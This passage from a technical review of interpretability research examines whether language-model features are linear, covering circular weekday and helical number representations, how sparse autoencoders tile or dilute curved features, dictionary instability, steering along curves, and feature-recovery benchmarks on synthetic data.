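This worked in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals. It failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. A constant offset, as in the word analogies, is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, so a relation that fails this test also has no constant offset between these activations.

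Earlier work had found the same contrast between capitals and chief executives even though the model had learned both relations well, so linearity isn't simply a sign of knowledge. Lee and colleagues point out that linearity correlates with frequency, but that nobody knows whether frequency causes it. If it does, the strong form would be least accurate for rare facts, which SAEs are also most likely to lack latents for.

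### Readable but not used

A probe can predict a feature accurately from a direction that the model doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) demonstrated this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model the names of 8,000 people, each followed by "was born in 19", and trained linear probes to predict the year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. To test a probe's direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the component from another person's activation. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's.

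They compared three ways of finding the direction. Ordinary least squares minimises only the prediction error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights. Distributed alignment search trains the direction to make the swaps succeed, regardless of prediction error.

| Method | Error in predicting the year (variance = 1) | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
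| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The most accurate probe had no causal effect, since the error was 13.7 with or without the swap. Part of its accuracy came from overfitting. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 examples, least squares would explain about half the variance in its training targets even if they were pure noise.

The formula for the probe's weights shows what goes wrong. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

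w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the feature, σ² its variance, n the number of examples and λ the penalty, which is zero for least squares. Suppose the model uses a component with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 and ignores another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10. The second component improves the prediction very little, explaining 1% of the feature's variance compared with 25% for the first, but it almost completely determines the probe's direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

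Overfitting isn't the only cause. Emneby and colleagues studied a small transformer for which they could enumerate every input. The least-squares probe was almost perpendicular to the causal directions, at 89.8 degrees, while the ridge probe was 29 degrees away. They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions, not on prediction. They chose theirs this way on the same data they used for the final comparison, which somewhat favours ridge regression.

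The birth-year experiment also shows that finding a successful direction can prove little. Even the best direction removed only about half of the error. The remaining error might come from birth-year information in other directions or at other tokens, or from people whose birth year the model doesn't know.

### Circles

The best-known counterexamples to the strong form are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, in calendar order. GPT-2 does the same with the years of the twentieth century.

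To show that these are more than pairs of ordinary features, they needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature can be split. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can separate it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like different breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

Seven equally common days, evenly spaced around a circle, can't be split into independent parts. Identifying a day takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of information. However we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible days, so the two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits, whereas independent coordinates would share none. Four seasons arranged the same way form a square. If we align the axes with its sides, the two coordinates are independent, so the seasons can be represented by a pair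 of yes-or-no features.

Real activations never meet the definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned the definitions into two scores. One is the smallest amount of information that the coordinates share under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line, which is high for features that are never active together. They computed these scores for 1,000 groups of SAE latents with similar directions in GPT-2. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Few of the other high-scoring groups had an obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues couldn't determine whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

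Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers trained a linear probe to find the plane of the circle, moved the activation to another day's position in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

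These experiments show that the model reads the day from the plane, but not that it adds days by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama handles such questions with ordinary base-10 addition.

### What a circle refutes

A circular representation of the days of the week is incompatible with some versions of the linearity assumption but not others. No fixed vector represents "one day later", because each step around the circle turns about 51 degrees from the last and the seven steps add up to zero. The subspace and intervention versions therefore fail for the day of the week as a single variable. A linear probe can still detect any one day, because the days form a heptagon and a straight line can separate one corner from the other six.

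The circle doesn't contradict the idea that activations are sums. A day at angle θ on a circle of radius r contributes

r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v

where u and v are fixed perpendicular directions. The network can add this to the contributions of other features in the usual way. What fails is the assumption that each feature needs only one direction. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in the first sense but not in the second, and Yao and colleagues also treat a plane as compatible with linearity. For an SAE the second sense matters, because each latent has a single direction.

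Numbers have a related structure. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in 2025 that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B arrange numbers along a helix and use trigonometry to add them. In its simplest form, a number a contributes

a · w + r cos(2πa/T) · u + r sin(2πa/T) · v

where T is the number of steps in one turn and w is a third direction. This also stays in a fixed subspace, now with three dimensions. It contains a straight part, since the position along w increases steadily with the number, even though the path as a whole is curved.

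*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the measurement version works and the intervention version fails. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict the distribution of the next number. As the mean changed from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations followed a curve. Nine linear probes, one for each mean tested, identified the right mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer.

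A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Steering the activation in a straight line from 300 to 700 took it off the curve, which made the predicted distribution much too wide when its mean reached 500. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activation along the curve instead, the width stayed much closer to the correct value.

### One circle or seven directions?

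The seven points for the days don't determine what lies between them, so a model could have seven one-dimensional features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Each day would have its own direction, and the seven directions would happen to lie in the same plane. These features would fit the additive model without any change to it. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues similarly placed five unrelated sparse features at the corners of a pentagon.

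Engels and colleagues found a hint that the circle is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. But clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much as clock times did.

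The model also didn't seem to use this movement. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a time-of-day direction outside the plane shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane.

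When a sentence became less definite about whether something happened on Monday or Tuesday, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction, not around the circle into the gap between the days. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre. One would expect this if each day were a separate feature with a variable strength.

They also steered the model around the circle in equal increments at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect was small near each of the seven days and large between them, so the model's behaviour changed in steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, which probably explains why another group had found smooth behaviour when steering near the output.

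The evidence for seven separate states is good but not conclusive. The steps became smaller when Gupta and colleagues excluded the scores of weekday names from the output, so part of the effect comes from the words themselves. Days are also discrete, so a circle for colour might behave differently. Seven independent features wouldn't explain the calendar order, though correlations in the training data might. A ring of points is weak evidence for a continuous feature until someone tests the gaps between the points.

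### A code that shares its directions

A counterexample from recurrent networks violates more of the additive model. These networks read one token at a time and store all the information they carry forward in a single state vector. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that a type of recurrent network called a GRU can represent a token's position by distance from the centre, in layers like those of an onion.

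A simplified version shows why this is harder to accommodate than a circle. Suppose a network stores two tokens, each either +1 or −1, along a single direction, and gives the second token a tenth of the weight of the first. Its state is then

s = t₁ + 0.1 t₂

and the possible values are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The second token is −1, +1, −1 and +1 in these four cases, so no threshold on s can read it. One has to work out the first token, subtract it and then read what remains.

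The state is still a sum, but the two tokens don't have separate directions or even separate planes. In the additive model, the length of a contribution gives the strength of a feature. Here the length determines which feature is present, so making a contribution ten times smaller turns "+1 in first place" into "+1 in second place". A method that looks for more directions, or for planes instead of lines, can't separate these features.

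This refutes the strong form for neural networks in general. It is much weaker evidence about today's language models, because Lee and colleagues list no example of such a code in a transformer.

### Which part of a curve does a model use?

Even if a feature lies along a curve, a model may use only part of the curve's shape. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a case where the curve itself seems to matter. They showed that a model deciding where to break a line tracks the number of characters so far by manipulating a curved representation of that count.

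In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers, using 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. They found that in layer 13, the numbers lie along a curve, but a single straight direction carries the information that affects the answer. The value along this direction can be a nonlinear function of the number, as long as the direction stays the same.

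The model then combines the two numbers by addition. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, but along a different direction, and the result is

x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a strength. In the plane of v₁ and v₂, a straight line separates the cases in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results.

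Hindupur and colleagues tested the account by copying parts of the activations from one prompt to another. When they copied activations from the pair (60, 10) into a prompt with the pair (3, 10), the model answered 3. The copied activations carried the information that the first number was larger, not the number 60. Replacing the components along v₁ and v₂ separately had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole plane, which is direct evidence for additivity.

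The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Comparing numbers requires only their order, which a straight direction can represent. If numbers lie on a helix, the position along its axis would be enough for comparison, while addition could use the circular part. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison for this reason. Whether a representation counts as linear may therefore depend on the computation that uses it, so researchers need to test how a model uses the representation in each task separately.

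*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much of an activation is straight without naming any features first. If a feature has its own direction and its strength can vary, the activation can move along that direction and still be one the network might produce. But a point on a circle around the origin can move only at right angles to its direction from the origin. The method therefore estimates the directions in which similar activations vary and projects the activation onto them, which should keep the straight parts and remove the curved ones.

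Mackey and colleagues separated the straight part of the representations from the rest in a small network that had learned two tasks. The network added numbers modulo 53 using circular representations, and it reproduced a list of eight sparse inputs. Keeping only the straight part preserved the network's ability to reproduce the list but reduced addition to guessing. Keeping only the rest had the reverse effect. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the straight part contained most of the interpretable content, except in tasks with known curved representations. However, the researchers measured interpretable content with a linear map from activations to next-token scores, which could miss information that the model stores along curves.

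## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a curved feature?

A feature that lies along a circle spans a plane, but each SAE latent has only one direction. An SAE can still reconstruct the circle using several latents, in more than one way.

Suppose every activation is a point on a unit circle centred on the origin. One possible dictionary has n directions spaced evenly around the circle. Only the latent nearest to the point is active, with a value equal to the cosine of the angle between them. The explained variance is then

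½ + (n / 4π) · sin(2π / n)

which is 95% for eight directions and 99% for sixteen. Another dictionary has just four directions, plus and minus each axis. The point at angle θ in the first quadrant is cos θ times one direction plus sin θ times another, so two active latents rebuild it exactly. The last column of the table gives the squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1, ignoring shrinkage.

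| Directions | Active at once | Explained variance | Average sum of latent values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 1.27 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 1 | 95% | 0.97 | 0.147 |
| 16 | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.112 |

The four-latent code reconstructs the feature exactly and needs the smallest dictionary, but the sixteen-latent code has a lower loss. If the penalty is instead λ per active latent, the eight-latent code also has a lower loss than the four-latent code once λ exceeds 0.05. Someone who inspected those eight latents would see eight separate concepts that never occur together, although there is only one feature.

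### How many latents can one curve take up?

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this circle and found that the SAEs did tile it, with each latent covering its own stretch of the curve. As the dictionary grew, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

They worried that a large SAE might use its latents on common curved features instead of learning rarer ones. In their scaling model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

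Their own experiments suggest that this may not happen in practice. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign of each axis. A fixed threshold probably explains this. For a latent to turn on only within 22.5 degrees of its direction at distance 1, its threshold must be 0.92. With that threshold, it never turns on at distance 0.5, and at distance 2 it turns on within 62 degrees, so two or three of the eight latents are on at once. TopK selects latents by comparing them with one another, so distance shouldn't stop it from tiling, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

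They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs, where it should produce latents with nearly identical directions. In some SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the SAE they examined closely, none of those neighbours activated over 250 million tokens. This rules out only very fine tiling. About 26 latents spaced evenly around a circle would have neighbours at a cosine of 0.97, but with eight latents the cosine would be only 0.71.

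### Capturing a curve with a fixed group

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define what it would mean for an SAE to represent a curve well. They start from a generalisation of the additive model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ gᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few features i that are active

Here mᵢ is a point on the curve or surface of feature i, and gᵢ maps it into activation space. The linear model is the special case in which every curve is a ray from the origin, so mᵢ is just a strength. The paper uses the general model to make exact statements and doesn't claim that networks follow it.

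Each curve lies in a subspace of k dimensions. For a circle k is 2, although a single angle is enough to specify a point on it. An SAE captures the curve at precision ε if one fixed group G of at most k latents rebuilds every point x on it:

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents i in G

where zᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ its direction.

Their recovery theorem has three conditions. The directions of some k latents must span exactly the curve's subspace. The mutual coherence μ of the whole dictionary must satisfy

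μ < 1 / (2k − 1)

The SAE must also reconstruct every point on the curve with an error of at most η. Orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionary then captures the curve with an error of at most a constant times η. For a circle, the absolute cosine between any two dictionary directions must be below 1/3.

The theorem assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that training will find them. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with a search that allows negative weights. If weights can't be negative, two latents can reach only a wedge of the plane, not a whole circle around the origin. A decoder bias of (−1, −1) would fix this, with latent values of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, but then both latents would have to equal 1 even when the feature was absent. The four-latent code avoids this but contains opposite directions, whose absolute cosine is 1. *Toward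 Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that such pairs make it unclear whether classical recovery theorems apply to SAEs.

### Shattering and dilution

An SAE that doesn't capture a curve can fail in two ways. In shattering, each latent covers one stretch of the curve and two latents are rarely active together, as in the eight-latent code for the circle. In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve. The full set of latents is then much larger than k, and no small subset of it reconstructs the curve.

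Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from 48 curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these shapes, all scaled to the same average size. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active, then measured how well about k latents could rebuild each shape's contribution.

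Capture was best with about four latents active. With fewer, the latents mixed unrelated curves, and with more, many redundant latents were active at each point. Even the best capture can't have been complete, because the 48 shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so an exact code for four of them takes about ten active latents. The latents' joint activity separated the curves most cleanly with 8 to 16 active. The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect, because its 48 subspaces have only about 126 dimensions in total, and superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it requires more than 128.

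### Curved features in Llama

The researchers collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts, using prompts such as "They are 40 years old." The activations for colours formed a curved surface, those for days a circle, and those for years a helix. The researchers then trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

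None of the sparse autoencoders captured the concepts compactly. Adding latents kept improving a concept's reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the concept needs, which suggests dilution. However, this result is an average over all nine concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues describe several of them, including temperature and age, as lines. Splitting can also spread a straight feature across many latents. Separate results for lines and curves would show whether curvature accounts for the extra latents.

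Individual latents responded to parts of a concept. For the days, different latents dominated in the regions around different days. For the years, some latents tracked the decade, while others tracked the final digit and so became active every ten years. The final-digit latents may just be detecting a token, since Llama 3 splits 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token.

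One test of whether the model uses the curves divided each concept into five to ten ranges and averaged the activations in each. It then moved an activation step by step from one average to the next. The model's output changed smoothly, for example from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning". This shows that the model uses the curves, but the steering used averaged activations, not SAE latents.

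### Regrouping the latents

If one curve is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by grouping latents with similar directions. This method can fail even in simple cases. The four latents of the exact code for a circle have cosines of 0 or −1 with one another, so their directions look unrelated or opposed.

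Bhalla and colleagues used joint activity instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if not, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero if latents i and j are independent given the states of all the others. For example, latents for "surgeon" and "ward" may often be active together only because both tend to be active in text about hospitals. Their coupling is then close to zero, but only if the dictionary also has a latent for hospitals. An algorithm then divides the latents into groups with strong couplings. Negative couplings count as well as positive ones, because latents that tile a curve exclude each other.

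The couplings should be mostly positive for capture, mostly negative for shattering and mixed for dilution, but their signs don't reliably identify the regime when latents can't be negative. For example, the exact four-latent code for a circle would also have mixed signs, because opposite latents can't be active together, while neighbours can.

The comparison of measures used three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not. But the conditional probability that one latent is active given that another is active did about as well as the couplings. This was a small test, with only nine latents, all chosen in advance. On a BatchTopK SAE, the full method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which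 tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

### Does curvature explain unstable dictionaries?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features account for three familiar complaints about SAEs: different training runs find different latents, steering with single latents works badly, and many latents are hard to explain. They don't test this interpretation directly.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the first problem. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and matched the latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. For one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of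 latents appeared in only one of nine runs.

They raised the possibility that different runs straighten curved features in different ways. This is plausible because rotating the eight-latent dictionary around the circle by any angle leaves the loss unchanged. But the rotated copy would still pass their test, because each of its directions is within 22.5 degrees of one in the original, a cosine of at least 0.92. Even with four directions, the nearest match is at most 45 degrees away, a cosine of at least 0.71. A circle can therefore lower the score only if the runs give it different numbers of latents or space them unevenly. Features with more dimensions could lower the score more, since rotating six latents that point both ways along three axes can reduce the best cosine to 0.58.

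Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAEs and found that the SAEs' directions agreed poorly, but their codes for any one curve had nearly the same geometry. This fits the researchers' account, but they acknowledge that any code that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve the curve's shape.

SAEs can be unstable even when no feature is curved. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) generated data in which every feature had a fixed direction. They measured agreement as the average absolute cosine between matched directions. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, because several latents could represent the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

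Gerasimov and colleagues also used straight features, but put 20 of their 100 in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs. This supports the part of Bhalla and colleagues' explanation that says different runs find different directions within the same subspace, but it shows that this can happen without a curved feature.

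The unstable latents, those that fail to reappear, don't look much like pieces of curves either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones. If tiling were the main cause of instability, we would expect more of the descriptions to mention ordered quantities, such as dates and temperatures. The unstable directions also span roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more than a few circles would need, though they could combine many small subspaces.

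Training choices have large effects on the same model, whose features are the same each time:

- Data: Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million.
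- Weight penalty: Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights in SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of latents common to different runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.
- Activation function: At a similar L0, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 10% of latents as unstable in a TopK SAE and 0.3% in a ReLU SAE, which explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

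Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK more consistent than ReLU on Pythia-160M. Many latents in their ReLU SAE were hardly ever active, which lowered its average consistency. In their TopK SAE, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.80 overall, 0.51 for the rarest latents, and 0.96 for the most common.

These results show that much of the instability depends on how researchers train the SAE, but they don't rule out curvature as a cause, because more data or a weight penalty might also change how an SAE tiles a curve. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of latents remained unstable even after 10 billion training tokens, and curved features could explain some of those. Nobody has yet tested whether latents for known curved features reappear as often as equally common latents for straight features.

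### Does it explain weak steering?

The argument is stronger for steering. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. Trying to turn Monday into Thursday by adding Thursday's direction at strength 1 therefore gives a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, only 0.45 from the centre. At strength 3 the nearest day is Thursday, but the activation is more than twice as far from the centre as any real day. Switching the Monday latent off and the Thursday latent on would give exactly the point for Thursday.

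Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B along straight and curved paths. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and made the curved path by fitting a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer. Along the curve, probability passed from each answer to the next. Along a straight path between the same endpoints, probability jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the answers. Sarfati and colleagues had seen a similar distortion with means of number lists.

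These experiments confirm that straight paths can leave the region of normal activations, but neither used SAE latents for steering. Both used concepts with a known order, while people often use SAEs to steer towards topics or styles that may not have one.

Other explanations of weak steering don't involve curves. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes latents that track what is in the input from latents that affect the output, and finds that the second kind steer much better. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty raised the share of successful steering attempts from 6.3% to 13.0%. They attribute the gain mainly to a smaller dictionary, since only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) keeps every concept linear but drops the assumption that concepts are at right angles,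 and uses this to explain why steering works on some inputs and not others. Latents that mix features because L0 was set wrong could also contribute.

Two results about neighbouring latents fit either view, because tiling a curve and splitting a straight feature both produce groups of similar latents. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the number and closeness of a latent's neighbours in the dictionary partly predict how strongly one has to steer with it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents with directions similar to a probe's tend to steer about equally well, and proposes adding them to the usual selection.

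### Does it explain latents that are hard to describe?

This claim has the least support. Shattering should make latents easy to describe. For example, "Monday" accurately describes a latent that covers one seventh of a circle, though it misses that the latent belongs to a cycle. Only dilution would make single latents hard to describe, and Bhalla and colleagues don't report interpretability scores for the latents in their diluted groups.

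Unstable latents can still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1.

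## Do the methods find the right features when both assumptions hold?

An SAE may return wrong directions because the network's features aren't linear or aren't sparse, or because training failed to find features that are both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers generate artificial activations as sparse sums of known directions. Both assumptions then hold, so any failure comes either from the method or from data that contain too little information for any method to succeed. SAEs recovered every feature in the small artificial datasets used to study L0 once L0 was set correctly, but they have done much worse on larger datasets.

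### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, the same 32-to-1 ratio as in a typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B. On average, 20 features were active per input, with strengths close to 1. The SAEs had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). The researchers counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction of at least one latent.

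In one version of the data, every feature was active on 1 input in 160. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000.

| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

With equal frequencies, BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, but it and the other two types that failed explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71%.

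An explained variance of 0.67 is only slightly better than random directions would achieve. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to a given activation have cosines of about 0.28 with it, and their weighted sum explains about 63% of it. By a similar estimate, the 20 true directions with the strongest readings explain only about 70%, because only about 7 of those readings come from active features. With a simple encoder, finding the true features therefore improves reconstruction very little, which gives training only a weak signal to follow.

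Crowding causes these failures. By the formula for nonlinear recovery, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 20 × ln 160 ≈ 101 dimensions, ignoring constants, and these data have 100. TopK's 99.9% shows that the activations still contain enough information to find the directions, so the task is possible and the other three failures are due to the algorithms. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeds because its strict limit on the number of active features for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

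With unequal frequencies, the SAEs found almost only the most common features. The percentages are low partly because many features were rare. An SAE that found only the most common 8% of features would cover about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and one that found the top 43% would cover nearly 99%.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did well only because the data were simple, since on Gemma a TopK SAE with random parts scored about as well as a fully trained one. But they also argue that these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the correct directions, so the Gemma result doesn't support their suspicion. When they repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated, TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for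 Matryoshka. With the training settings of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs came first instead of last, though that comparison left out TopK. Training settings may therefore matter as much as the type of SAE.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains wrong directions or because its encoder picks the wrong latents from a good dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two by replacing the encoder with a search that starts afresh for every activation. They used FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which looks for the code z that minimises

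½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction Dz from x.
2. Take each direction's dot product with what is left, and add a fixed fraction of it to that direction's weight.
3. Move every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would cross.
4. Push the weights a little further the way they have just moved, which speeds up the search.

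Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the activation equals the first. An encoder that projects the activation onto each direction gets 1 and 0.5, so the second feature appears half active. If λ is 0.1, step 2 uses a fraction of 0.5, and step 4 is left out, the first round gives weights of 0.45 and 0.20. As the first weight grows, it accounts for more of the activation, so the second weight shrinks and reaches zero in the eighth round. The first weight approaches 0.9 rather than 1 because of the penalty.

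The artificial data had between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also kept certain combinations of features out of the training data. During training, the first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and the test paired it with features from the second half. A method that has learned to rely on the features that occurred with the first feature in training, instead of on the first feature itself, will fail this test.

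Each method's score was the correlation between the true strengths and the values of the matching latents. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, at every size. So the activations contained enough information to estimate the strengths, given the right directions. The next table compares learned dictionaries on data with 100 features.

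| Dictionary from | Code from | Correlation with true strengths |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA alternating with dictionary updates | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| ReLU or JumpReLU SAE | The SAE's own encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| ReLU or JumpReLU SAE | FISTA | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| TopK SAE | FISTA | About 0.87 |

For ReLU and JumpReLU, a better search on the same dictionary hardly helped, so the main problem is the dictionary. Varying λ from 0.001 to 2 didn't close the gap. Correcting the lengths of the dictionary's directions didn't close it either, so the directions themselves were wrong.

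TopK, by contrast, learned a good dictionary but had a weaker encoder. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, yet only 49% of the latents its encoder activated were correct. The same could be true of TopK on the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues. Their recovery score measures only directions, so it would miss encoder errors, and simply projecting that data onto the true directions picks mostly wrong features.

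At 5,000 features, every method that had to learn its dictionary failed, with average cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35. TopK activated the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. But they used 5,000 training examples at every size. With 10 of 5,000 features active in each example, each feature occurs in about 10 examples, so a shortage of data could explain part of this failure.

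In a test with 100 features, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the correlation for the dictionary learned with FISTA from about 0.5 to 0.98. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data. Too little data therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' failure at this number of features.

The true feature directions in real activations are unknown, so the directions a method finds can't be compared with them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained probes on each method's codes for eight text classification tasks.

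| Model | Dictionary learned with FISTA | SAE | Probe on the activations themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.6% |

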